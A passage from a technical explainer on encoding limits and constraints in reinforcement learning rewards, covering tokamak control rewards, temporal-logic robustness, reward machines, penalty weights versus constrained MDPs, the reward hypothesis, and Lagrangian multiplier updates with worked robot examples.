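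They also warn that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve anything but the worst component. The formula can even reverse that incentive. At α = −5, scores of (0, 0.5) combine to 0.038, which is more than (0, 1) gives, so a policy failing on one objective earns slightly more by getting worse at the other. A true minimum or a geometric mean would not have this flaw.

Degrave and colleagues enforced operational limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, without scores. The simulator ends the episode when the policy exceeds a limit, and the policy receives a large negative reward. They say that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which control of the plasma fails. A tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions should therefore have a separate protection system.

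In the first demonstration on the real device, the controller's root-mean-square error was 0.62 kA for the current and 0.75 cm for the shape, well within the aims. This error averages over time, so it does not show whether every boundary point stayed within 2 cm at every moment.

### What later tokamak work changed

Tracey and colleagues kept the structure of the reward but changed the reference values. With the original values, the shape score is already 1 at an error of 0.5 cm, so the policy gains nothing from greater accuracy. On the simple task of holding a plasma in its starting shape, policies trained with those values had an average shape error of 0.57 cm in simulation. When the researchers set "good" to 0 and "bad" to 0.025 (2.5 cm), the error fell to 0.20 cm.

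The same change can ruin training on a harder task. In the "snowflake" task, the policy has to create two X-points some distance apart and then bring them together. The researchers applied the narrower values to the X-point score, either from the start or only in a second phase of training. The table gives average errors in simulation over five training runs.

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) |
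|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| Original values, with a second phase of training | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Original values first, narrow values in the second phase | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Narrow values from the start | 1.20 | 4.54 |

Policies trained with the narrow values from the start typically failed to bring the second X-point to the right place. This is hard to learn because an X-point that is 5 cm off scores 0.1 with the original values but about 0.006 with the narrow ones, so early improvements barely change the reward. The strongly negative α made learning even harder, because the poor X-point score hid any progress on the other objectives.

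Tracey and colleagues tried narrowing the values gradually on the simple task and found no significant improvement over the original values. They hypothesize that the part of the algorithm that predicts future reward adapts too slowly when the reward function keeps changing.

Policies that scored better in simulation also did not always do better on the real tokamak. In the simple task, the policy trained with the narrow values had half the simulated shape error of an otherwise similar policy (0.18 cm against 0.35 cm), but its error on TCV was larger (0.86 cm against 0.70 cm). The comparison uses one experiment per policy, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, it suggests that refining the reward stops helping once the simulator's errors are larger than the error the reward is meant to remove.

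Other groups have adopted the approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers for a tokamak in San Diego, trained with a reward that is 1 when the plasma's shape matches the target and falls to 0 when the shape is very different. One of the later controllers kept the average distance from the target shape below 1.2 cm in most experiments. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists reinforcement learning controllers for three other devices, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U.

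### Bounds on order and time

The scores so far apply to one moment, but many requirements cover a stretch of time. For these, STL has the operators "always", whose robustness is the minimum of the robustness values at each time step, and "eventually", whose robustness is the maximum. If the robot's speeds over five steps are 1.2, 1.3, 1.7, 1.2 and 1.1 m/s, the robustness of "always between 1.0 and 1.5" is −0.2, because of the third step. The mean tolerance score for the same five steps is 0.92.

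"Until" combines the two. Suppose the robot must stay below 1.5 m/s until it is within 1 metre of its dock. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, give the rule:

1. Pick a moment at which the robot might count as having arrived, and compute the robustness of "within 1 metre" at that moment.
2. Compute the robustness of the speed limit at every step up to and including that moment.
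3. Take the smallest of all these values.
4. Repeat this for every possible moment and keep the largest result.

For example, suppose the robot's speeds are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.3 m/s, and its distances from the dock are 3, 2 and 0.6 metres. The first two moments score −2 and −1 because the robot is still too far away. The third scores 0.1, the smallest of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The robustness of the whole requirement is the largest of these three scores, 0.1. The robot therefore met the requirement, and it came closest to breaking it when it drove at 1.4 m/s.

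Robustness over a long period is hard to use as a reward. Standard algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current situation, but the minimum over a trip depends on everything the robot has done so far. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues add that the running value of a long requirement is a poor guide to whether the robot will meet it.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, also point out that when outcomes are random, maximising average robustness can favour a policy that does very well on a few runs and breaks the requirement on most. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from people. One policy's closest approach is 3 metres on 40% of trips and 0.9 metres on the rest, so its average robustness is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.74. Another policy's closest approach is 1.2 metres on every trip, so its average robustness is only 0.2, even though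 it always meets the requirement. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of meeting the requirement.

Some requirements about order need no memory. If both the goal and the lava end the episode, "avoid lava until you reach the goal" needs only one reward for the goal, one for lava and one for every other step. These rewards are still easy to choose badly. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022) randomly drew 1,000 sets of rewards for a small grid, all with lava lowest and the goal highest. In 90.5% of cases, the best policy under those rewards was worse than some other policy, which was at least as likely to have reached the goal by any given time, no more likely to have touched lava, and strictly better somewhere on at least one of these two measures.

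One of their examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary step and 0 for the goal. Two ordinary steps cost more than ending the episode in lava, so the agent has little reason to stay out of it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the following condition prevents such failures:

lava reward < (step reward) / (1 − γ) < goal reward

The middle term is the discounted total for wandering forever. Reaching the goal must be better than that, and touching lava must be worse. The condition does not limit how often the agent touches lava, so in a risky environment the resulting policy might still touch it on a third of its trips.

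When the reward must depend on earlier events, designers can use a reward machine, a small diagram of states with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. For a robot that must collect a parcel before visiting the customer, the states might be "no parcel", "carrying" and "delivered". Arriving at the customer's door earns 1 if the machine is in "carrying" and nothing if it is in "no parcel". The agent observes the machine's state along with its surroundings, so the reward again depends only on what it can currently observe. Castellano and colleagues similarly let an agent see how much of its damage budget remained.

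Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use short STL requirements as the events that move the machine from one state to another. They also allow several machines at once and take a weighted sum of their rewards, so success on one task can again offset failure on another. Bozkurt and colleagues instead derive the machine from the STL requirement itself, with clocks to track time limits. They show that a policy with the maximum return of 1 meets the requirement with probability 1. This guarantee does not cover policies with lower returns. In their simulations, the policies met long requirements more often than policies trained on robustness.

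Reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL) can each express tasks that the other cannot. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of stating an objective. LTL is an older relative of STL that works with true-or-false statements and gives no robustness value. An LTL formula is either true or false of a whole run, whereas a reward machine can give more reward for a second parcel. A reward machine's discounted total depends on when the parcel arrives, but the LTL formula "eventually a parcel arrives" is true however late it comes.

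### When temporal objectives cannot be learned with guarantees

An agent with an LTL objective tries to maximise the probability that the formula holds. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a finite number of interactions with an unknown environment unless some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. "True for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the trap" do not.

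Their argument uses two simple environments. In each, the agent has two buttons. Each press of one button takes it to the goal with probability *p*, and each press of the other takes it to a trap with probability *p*. Otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which button can lead to the goal. The best policy is to keep pressing that button, which is certain to reach the goal eventually.

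To find out which button is right, the agent has to see at least one of them work. In *N* presses, the probability of this is at most

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With 1,000 presses and *p* at one in a million, this is about 0.1%. The agent almost certainly has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it is certain to end up in the trap. More presses help for this value of *p*, but any fixed number of presses is too few if *p* is small enough.

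Ordinary discounted rewards avoid the problem because events in the distant future count for little. If *p* is tiny, both buttons have nearly the same discounted return, so a wrong guess barely lowers it. A deadline has a similar effect. "Reach the goal within 200 steps" can be checked after 200 steps, so a guarantee is possible.

Yang and colleagues list other ways around the result. An algorithm can report a confidence interval, though it may be too wide to be useful. The designer can also assume something about the environment, for example that *p* is never below a known value, or replace the objective with a similar one that is easier to learn. For most bounds on a robot or a game character, though, a deadline is the simplest choice, since the episodes end anyway.

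### High totals and broken bounds

With the tolerance function from the first example, a robot that always drives at 1.55 m/s scores 0.9 at every step. A second robot that drives at 1.25 m/s on 90% of steps and at 2.1 m/s on the rest also averages 0.9, even though it breaks the speed limit on one step in ten and the first robot breaks it on every step.

In the tokamak studies, policies sometimes scored high while missing an aim. Tracey and colleagues took a policy that scored 98.5 out of 100 and, without retraining it, raised the target for the plasma's current by 20 kA. The policy still scored 89.9, although the error in the current was 5.7 kA, more than the 5 kA that Degrave and colleagues had named as a reasonable aim. When Tracey's group instead moved the target shape down by 10 cm, the policy scored 84.7 with a shape error of 3.4 cm, against an aim of 2 cm. During training on the original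 task, the reward stayed at about 80 for a long time while the policy still failed to produce one of the required plasma shapes.

A positive robustness value for "always" means that the bound held throughout one run, but the policy may break it in the next. To find out how often a policy meets a bound, the designer has to record the attribute itself over many runs and compare it with the threshold.

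## Fixed penalty weights and what one reward can express

Most hand-written reward functions handle a bound by subtracting an indicator cost *c*, multiplied by a fixed penalty weight *w*, from the task reward at every step. With several bounds, the formula is

reward = task reward − *w*₁*c*₁ − *w*₂*c*₂ − …

The thresholds don't appear in the reward, so the designer has to hope that some choice of weights leads to a policy that meets the thresholds. For the parcel robot, it is easy to check whether such weights exist.

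### A weight for the wet floor

The fast route earns 10 and crosses the wet floor once, so with a penalty weight it is worth 10 − *w*. The slow route is still worth 6. If the robot takes the fast route with probability *p*, its average penalised return is

*p*(10 − *w*) + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + (4 − *w*)*p*

This is a straight line in *p*, so unless the line is flat, its highest point is at one end.

| Weight | Average penalised return | Best policy | Trips through the zone |
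|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 + *p* | always fast | 100% |
| 3.9 | 6 + 0.1*p* | always fast | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | all policies tie | anything from 0% to 100% |
| 4.1 | 6 − 0.1*p* | always slow | 0% |
| 5 | 6 − *p* | always slow | 0% |

An engineer who raises the weight between training runs will see the share of crossings drop from 100% to 0%. At a weight of exactly 4, the policy that crosses on 20% of trips is among the best, but so is the policy that crosses on every trip. Which policy training produces then depends on its starting point and on chance.

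Real tasks are usually less abrupt, because the gain from breaking a limit varies with the situation. Suppose the robot makes ten equally common kinds of trip, and the fast route gains 1 point on the first kind, 2 on the second, and so on up to 10. The robot takes the fast route whenever the gain exceeds the weight. With a weight of 8.5, it crosses the wet floor only on trips that gain 9 or 10, which are 20% of all trips. It meets the bound exactly, and no other policy that meets the bound earns more.

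A bound of 15% is still hard to meet exactly with a fixed weight, because the share jumps from 20% to 10% as the weight passes 9. The best policy for this bound crosses on every trip that gains 10 and on half of those that gain 9. With thousands of kinds of trip, the jumps would be too small to matter, but the designer would still have to find the right weight, which depends on the gains as well as the bound. If every gain doubled, the weight for a 20% bound would have to rise from 8.5 to about 17.

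### Searching for weights in a video game

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to find good weights in a small game map called Arena. The agent has to walk to a goal, and it earns a small reward for progress and a further reward on arrival. Three bounds require it to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

The researchers tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination. They trained one agent per combination for 3 million steps and tested its final policy on 1,000 episodes.

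| Bounds | Training runs | Runs that met the bounds and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

When the marker bound was the only one, the agent satisfied it at all seven weights and also performed well at the task at weights up to 2. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a goal, but avoiding lava interferes much more. Most of the 49 agents trained with both bounds either broke a bound or did poorly at the task.

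The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. The search covered every combination, so 0.1 with 1 and 0.25 with 2 must have failed. This suggests that engineers can't choose the weights one at a time, since a good value for one depends on the others. Searching all combinations soon becomes impractical. The three searches took 399 runs and about 1.2 billion steps, and adding a fifth bound would mean searching 16,807 combinations.

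The experiment is better evidence that good weights are hard to find than that none exist. Roy and colleagues were proposing constrained training as the alternative, and a plain grid search is a weak baseline. They acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search strategy can make the search easier. Good weights may also lie between the seven values, and with one run per combination, some failures may be due to unlucky training.

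### The case against fixed weights

In a position paper revised in 2026, Ramirez and colleagues argue more generally that fixed weights are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They give three reasons.

**There may be no right weight.** Their example is a problem with one variable, *x*, between 0 and π/2:

minimise cos *x* subject to sin *x* ≤ ε

Take ε = 0.5. As *x* grows, cos *x* falls and sin *x* rises, so the solution is to increase *x* until sin *x* reaches 0.5. This happens at *x* = π/6, where cos *x* is about 0.87. With a penalty weight *c*, the problem becomes

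minimise cos *x* + *c* sin *x*

The graph of this function bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. Its value is 1 at *x* = 0 and *c* at *x* = π/2. A weight below 1 therefore selects π/2, where sin *x* is 1, twice the limit. A weight above 1 selects 0, where sin *x* is 0 and cos *x* has its worst possible value. A weight of exactly 1 doesn't select the right answer either, because the function is about 1.37 there and 1 at both ends.

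The same thing can happen to a robot that is not allowed to act at random. Suppose the bound is at most 2 metres of wet floor per trip, and the robot has three routes:

| Route | Wet floor (metres) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 2 | 6.5 |
| Slow | 0 | 6 |

The middle route is the best one within the bound. With a weight of *w* per metre, it earns 6.5 − 2*w*. It beats the slow route only if *w* is below 0.25 and the fast route only if *w* is above 0.4375, so no weight makes it the highest-scoring route.

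A plot of reward against metres of wet floor shows why. At 2 metres, a straight line from the slow route to the fast route passes through a reward of 6.8, but the middle route earns only 6.5. It therefore sits in a dent in the plot's upper edge, and a weighted sum can't select a point in a dent. Ramirez and colleagues add that a designer would have to solve the constrained problem first to find out whether there is a dent near the limit.

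**Finding the right weight takes repeated training runs.** The weight sets how much the limited quantity counts against the task, but the level that results is known only after training. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a neural network classifier in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Their first two training runs left 25% and 85% of the parameters nonzero. They then repeatedly halved the range of weights and needed five more runs to get within one percentage point of 50%. They say a constrained method can reach the target in a single run.

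In another experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target gave an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% when the training procedure adjusted the weight automatically. They concede that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 may well find one that works, so good weights probably exist in this case, but only in a narrow range.

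They give several reasons why searching for penalty weights is hard. A weight has no meaning by itself, because it converts between quantities with different units. Its effect on the outcome is often non-linear. A value that works for one task or network may fail for another. When there are several limits, the weights have to be chosen together.

**Relaxing a requirement is harder to notice when it is expressed as a weight.** If a team relaxes a 20% limit to 30%, anyone can see the change. Lowering a weight from 5 to 4 may relax the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap. Its developers could allow a small gap in exchange for accuracy and then report only the accuracy.

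This argument is weaker if engineers keep the 20% limit in their requirements and test every trained policy against it. The limit then stays visible whatever objective they train on, but they still have to search for the weight.

The experiments in the position paper involve classifiers rather than agents, so the Arena search is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Ramirez and colleagues also limit their criticism in an important way. They have no objection to classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, as the hinge penalty does. For the parcel robot, such a method would maximise

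6 + 4*p* − *W* max(0, *p* − 0.2)

Up to 20%, each extra crossing raises this score, but beyond 20% it lowers the score as long as *W* is above 4. Any weight above 4 therefore gives exactly the right policy, and the designer doesn't need to find a precise value.

*p* is a share of many trips, but on a single trip the robot either crosses the zone or doesn't, so its "share" is 1 or 0 and its hinge penalty is 0.8*W* or 0. The hinge therefore again acts as a fixed weight on each crossing. At *W* = 4.5, the penalty per crossing is 3.6, and the robot always takes the fast route.

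### When a weight is the better tool

Ramirez and colleagues accept a weight for soft preferences. They also accept one for a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, if the proxy has no clear threshold.

A weight is also the natural choice when the designer knows how many points the harm should subtract from the reward. Suppose the only harm from a wet crossing is that someone has to dry the robot's wheels, and this is as bad as 3 points of delay. The penalty weight should then be 3. The fast route is worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than 6, so the robot should take it every time, and a 20% limit would only make the warehouse worse off.

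Fixed weights are also simpler to run. The designer has one objective, which any standard algorithm can optimise, and no additional training procedure to choose and debug. Constrained methods can oscillate or diverge, particularly when they have to estimate costs from small batches of data, and the remedies add more settings. Ramirez and colleagues concede all of this and agree that moderate tuning of the weights often gives an acceptable result.

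They reply that convenience doesn't justify turning a non-negotiable requirement into something the system can trade away. This seems right for a legal limit or a memory budget, but a fixed weight and a few training runs may be enough for a character that should jump on about 10% of steps.

### Constraints as a linear programme

The trouble with weights has a mathematical explanation, which Szepesvári (2020) sets out in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. It begins by describing a policy through its visit frequencies, that is, how often the agent takes each action in each state. For a state *s* and an action *a*, with discounting, the frequency is

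*x*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × the expected discounted number of times the agent takes *a* in *s*

The factor 1 − γ makes all the frequencies add up to 1. The expected return and the expected cost are then simple sums:

(1 − γ)R = the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions

(1 − γ)C = the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) × *c*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions

Not every set of frequencies is possible, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. It gets there either by starting in the state, which has probability μ(*s*), or by moving there from another state or staying put. For each state, this gives the equation

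sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) over *a* = (1 − γ)μ(*s*) + γ × sum of *x*(*s*′, *a*′)P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) over *s*′ and *a*′

where P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) is the probability that action *a*′ in state *s*′ leads to *s*.

A constrained Markov decision process is a linear programme because it maximises a linear function of the frequencies *x*(*s*, *a*) subject to linear equations and inequalities. Each bound adds one inequality. The solution gives a policy that takes action *a* in state *s* with probability equal to *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the total frequency of all actions in *s*.

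To solve the linear programme directly, the designer has to know all the transition probabilities and list every state. This is impossible for a robot with a camera, so practical methods learn from experience instead. The linear programme is still useful for understanding what the solution looks like.

The parcel robot makes one decision per trip, so its programme has only two frequencies:

maximise 10*x*(fast) + 6*x*(slow) subject to *x*(fast) + *x*(slow) = 1 and *x*(fast) ≤ 0.2

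A linear programme that has a solution always has one at a corner of the region it allows. Without the bound, that region is the line from "always slow" to "always fast", and its corners are the two deterministic policies. The bound cuts the line at 20%, which creates a new corner. The best policy is at this corner, which mixes the two routes, so it has to be random.

Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that with *n* constraints, there is always a best policy that randomises in at most *n* states. For example, the robot with ten kinds of trip and a 15% limit has one constraint, and it needs to randomise only on the trips that gain 9.

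Randomness can be hard to defend outside a simulation. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that rolls a die to decide what each customer sees, and says the same problem arises with autonomous cars. Engineers can record the random numbers and reproduce a decision later, but would still have to explain why it was left to chance.

If randomness is ruled out, however, even checking whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, as Feinberg proved in 2000. His proof uses a map of *N* towns joined by one-way roads. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town, and a non-random policy always takes the same road out of each town. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, fix the discounted total at the value it has if the agent comes home after exactly *N* steps. Such an agent has to visit every town once before it returns. Checking whether a feasible policy exists therefore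 settles whether the map has a round trip through all the towns, a well-known hard problem.

### Why the correct weight is not enough

Each constraint has a weight that reflects how much return the agent would gain if the limit were slightly looser. For the parcel robot the weight is 4, because the average return rises by 0.04 for every percentage point added to the limit. A designer who knows this weight cannot always solve the problem by putting it in the reward function and training an agent in the ordinary way. Szepesvári calls the belief that this works the "scalarization fallacy" and uses an example with two states, left and right, to show what goes wrong.

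In the left state, the agent can stay or move right. In the right state, it can only stay. Each action gives two rewards. One is the objective, and the other must average at least 0.

| State and action | Objective | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left, move right | 1 | −1 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 1 |

Only the first step counts, since the example sets γ to 0. The agent starts on the left with probability β, and when it does, it stays there with probability *q*. The two averages are

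objective = 1 − β*q*

second reward = 1 − 2β + β*q*

Lowering *q* raises the objective, but the constraint requires *q* to be at least (2β − 1) / β. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, the best *q* is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so it stays on three out of four of those starts and has an average objective of 0.4. If it always stayed, the average objective would be 0.2. If it always moved, the average objective would be 1, but the second reward would average −0.6.

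The best policy also depends on where the agent tends to start. If β is 0.5 or less, the agent can always move, because enough episodes start on the right to make up for the losses. If β is 1, it must always stay. For any value in between, it has to randomise, with a different *q* for each β. Unlike an ordinary decision problem, this one has no policy that depends only on the current state and is best for every starting distribution.

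The correct weight in this example is 1 when β is between 0.5 and 1. With that weight, the two rewards for moving right add up to 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for staying, so every *q* gives the same total. An algorithm that solved this problem perfectly could therefore return *q* = 0, which breaks the constraint. The same happens to the parcel robot at a weight of 4.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option with equal probability, every strategy breaks even, including always playing rock. But if the opponent can react, a player who always plays rock will start to lose, and the only safe strategy is to pick each option with equal probability. Similarly, the right policy for a constrained problem is the one that remains best even if the weight can change in response to it. Unlike a fixed weight, a multiplier changes during training whenever the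 policy drifts away from the limit.

### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints on averages.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when the claim holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. They prove that a reward function and a discount factor can reproduce the ranking if and only if it satisfies five conditions:

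- **Completeness.** For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, this remains true when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third prospect C, and the reverse also holds.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
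- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by that step's discount factor.

The reward in this theorem depends only on the latest observation and action, and the discount factor may vary from step to step. The first four conditions are the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, which economists use to define rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth is new.

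Constrained problems can break independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small environment of four histories, and the parcel robot example shows it too. The designer prefers a policy that takes the fast route on 10% of trips to one that always takes it, because the latter breaks the 20% limit. Suppose the robot instead uses the chosen policy on a random 20% of trips and takes the slow route on the rest. With "always fast", it crosses the zone on 20% of trips, which is allowed, and earns 6.8. With the other policy, it crosses on 2% of trips and earns 6.08. The designer now prefers "always fast", although both policies were mixed with the slow route in the same proportion.

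Continuity fails as well. The designer prefers the 20% policy to "always slow", and "always slow" to "always fast", which is not allowed. Continuity would then require some mixture of the 20% policy and "always fast" to be exactly as good as "always slow". But any mixture that gives "always fast" even a small weight crosses the zone on more than 20% of trips, so the designer rejects it.

It is debatable whether this counts against the hypothesis or against the constraint. Someone who considers independence part of being rational could say that the safety officer has not thought the limit through. If every crossing does the same harm regardless of how many others there are, the officer should be able to state how much reward would offset one crossing. This is a fair criticism of some limits, but an engineer whose limit comes from a contract or a regulator has to meet it as written, whatever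 preferences led to it.

Skalse and Abate reach a similar result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023) by looking at rankings of policies. The constraint ranks the robot's 20% policy first, then policies with fewer crossings, down to 0%, and then policies that break the limit, from just above 20% up to 100%. A reward with a fixed weight can't produce this order, because it can only rank policies by their share of crossings, from high to low or low to high, or treat them all as equal.

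Skalse and Abate prove the general result that one ordinary reward can replace a rule combining several returns only if the rule ranks policies by a fixed weighted sum of those returns. When a return is maximised under a limit, a single reward is enough only in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

Their result depends on treating a task as a complete ranking of policies. If a task only required one particular policy to be the best, a suitable reward would exist for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They argue for the stricter definition because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to compare imperfect ones correctly. They also describe Miura (2022), who defined a task as a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones, and found that constraints are strictly more expressive than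 a single reward under that definition too.

### Richer states and non-linear rewards

One could object that this assumes a fairly simple reward. A designer might be able to return to a single number by giving the agent more memory or by using a reward that isn't a plain sum.

Memory helps with some bounds. Suppose the robot works in blocks of 100 trips and can see how many times it has crossed the wet floor in the current block. The designer subtracts 5 for every crossing after the twentieth. The fast route then earns 10 for each of the first 20 crossings and 5 for each later one, which is less than the slow route's 6. The best policy is to cross exactly 20 times per block. It earns an average of 6.8 per trip, needs no randomness, and remains the best for any penalty above 4.

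However, this reward expresses a limit of 20 crossings in each block, whereas the original bound limits an average. Suppose people obstruct the corridor at random and force the robot over the wet floor on 20% of trips. The robot then meets the bound on the average but crosses more than 20 times in about 44% of blocks. If the officer cares about the count in each block, the reward with memory is the better translation, but it still doesn't express the bound on the average in a single reward.

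A non-linear reward doesn't restore it either. Let *f* be any function of what happens on a trip, however complicated. The robot's average score is

*p* × *f*(fast trip) + (1 − *p*) × *f*(slow trip)

This is again a straight line in *p*, so it can't have a single peak at 20%.

Subramani and colleagues prove a general version. One type of objective they compare assigns a number to each complete history and maximises the average. This type covers reward machines and is exactly as expressive as applying an arbitrary function to each history's return. Yet it can't express the goal of making a certain history at least 50% likely, with no preference among higher probabilities. To encourage that history, the function has to give it a higher number than the others, and then a higher probability is always better.

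The function has to be applied after the averaging instead. For the parcel robot, the designer could give each whole policy a single score. If the policy crosses on at most 20% of trips, the score is its average return. Otherwise, the score is minus the share of trips on which it crosses. The 20% policy scores highest, at 6.8, and all the other policies rank in the order that the constraint requires. But the designer can work out this score only from many trips, so the agent can't receive it as a reward for a particular step.

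Subramani and colleagues found no method that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They suspect the most expressive methods are intractable in general. Their comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state, and they leave the balance between expressiveness and tractability to later work.

A score of this kind can still guide training if it changes smoothly. Skalse and Abate point out that if the score is a differentiable function *U* of the average return R and the average cost C, an algorithm can improve the policy by following its gradient. By the chain rule,

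gradient of *U* = (∂*U*/∂R) × gradient of R + (∂*U*/∂C) × gradient of C

At any one moment, this is the gradient of a weighted sum like the one in a hand-written reward function, but the weights change as the averages change. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches a related conclusion for a wide class of problems that includes constrained ones. In general, no fixed reward function can express these problems, but they can be rewritten as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other sets the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then choose the policy, using a reward that changes during training.

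## Multipliers that adjust during training

The Lagrangian method is the most common way to change the reward during training. Like a hand-written reward function, it includes a penalty for each cost, but it replaces the fixed penalty weights with multipliers. The designer sets a bound on each cost, and that cost's multiplier rises or falls until the policy meets the bound.

### From the constraint to the update

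A constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy π with the highest return R(π) among those whose costs satisfy C₁(π) ≤ *d*₁, C₂(π) ≤ *d*₂ and so on. The Lagrangian combines all of this in one expression, with a multiplier λ for each constraint:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − *d*₁) − λ₂(C₂(π) − *d*₂) − …

The multipliers can't be negative. The constrained problem is then the same as

maximise over π the minimum over λ of L(π, λ)

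If a policy breaks a bound, the bracket for that bound is positive, so raising its multiplier lowers L without limit. If the policy meets every bound, no bracket is positive, so L is smallest when all the multipliers are zero, which leaves R(π). The policy that maximizes this minimum is therefore the feasible one with the highest return.

Training alternates between the two halves of this problem. For fixed multipliers, the terms λ₁*d*₁, λ₂*d*₂ and so on are the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with the highest return under the combined reward

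*r* − λ₁*c*₁ − λ₂*c*₂ − …

This is an ordinary reward function, and any standard algorithm can work on it. For a fixed policy, raising λ₁ by a small amount changes L by −(C₁(π) − *d*₁) times that amount. To reduce L, the multiplier has to move in the direction of C₁(π) − *d*₁:

λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + η(C₁(π) − *d*₁))

where η is the step size. The multiplier goes up when the policy breaks the bound and down when there is slack. The whole procedure is as follows:

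1. Set every multiplier to zero.
2. Run the current policy and record the reward and costs at each step.
3. Compute the combined reward with the current multipliers, and improve the policy on it.
4. Measure the average of each cost over recent steps.
5. Add η times the excess over the threshold to each multiplier. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
6. Return to step 2 until the policy and the multipliers stop changing.

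Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty weight is the special case in which η is zero, so the multiplier stays at its starting value. Updating the multipliers takes little extra computing. Their two timing tests used neural network classifiers, and the updates lengthened training by about 5% in one and less than 2% in the other.

### The parcel robot's multiplier

For the parcel robot, the fast route is worth 10 − λ and the slow route 6. Suppose that in each round the robot learns the best policy for the current multiplier λ, that the step size is 1, and that the robot takes the fast route when the two are tied. The threshold is 0.2, so a round of fast trips raises the multiplier by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a round of slow trips lowers it by 0.2.

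| Round | Multiplier | Value of the fast route | Best policy | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | always fast | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 9.2 | always fast | +0.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 8.4 | always fast | +0.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 7.6 | always fast | +0.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.8 | always fast | +0.8 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | always fast (tie) | +0.8 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | always slow | −0.2 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 5.4 | always slow | −0.2 |
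| 9 | 4.4 | 5.6 | always slow | −0.2 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | always slow | −0.2 |
| 11 | 4.0 | 6.0 | always fast (tie) | +0.8 |

From round 6 on, the same five rounds repeat. The robot takes the fast route in one of them, so it crosses the wet floor on 20% of trips and earns (10 + 4 × 6) / 5 = 6.8 on average. These averages match the best policy, but the robot doesn't follow that policy in any single round, because in each round it either always crosses the wet floor or never does.

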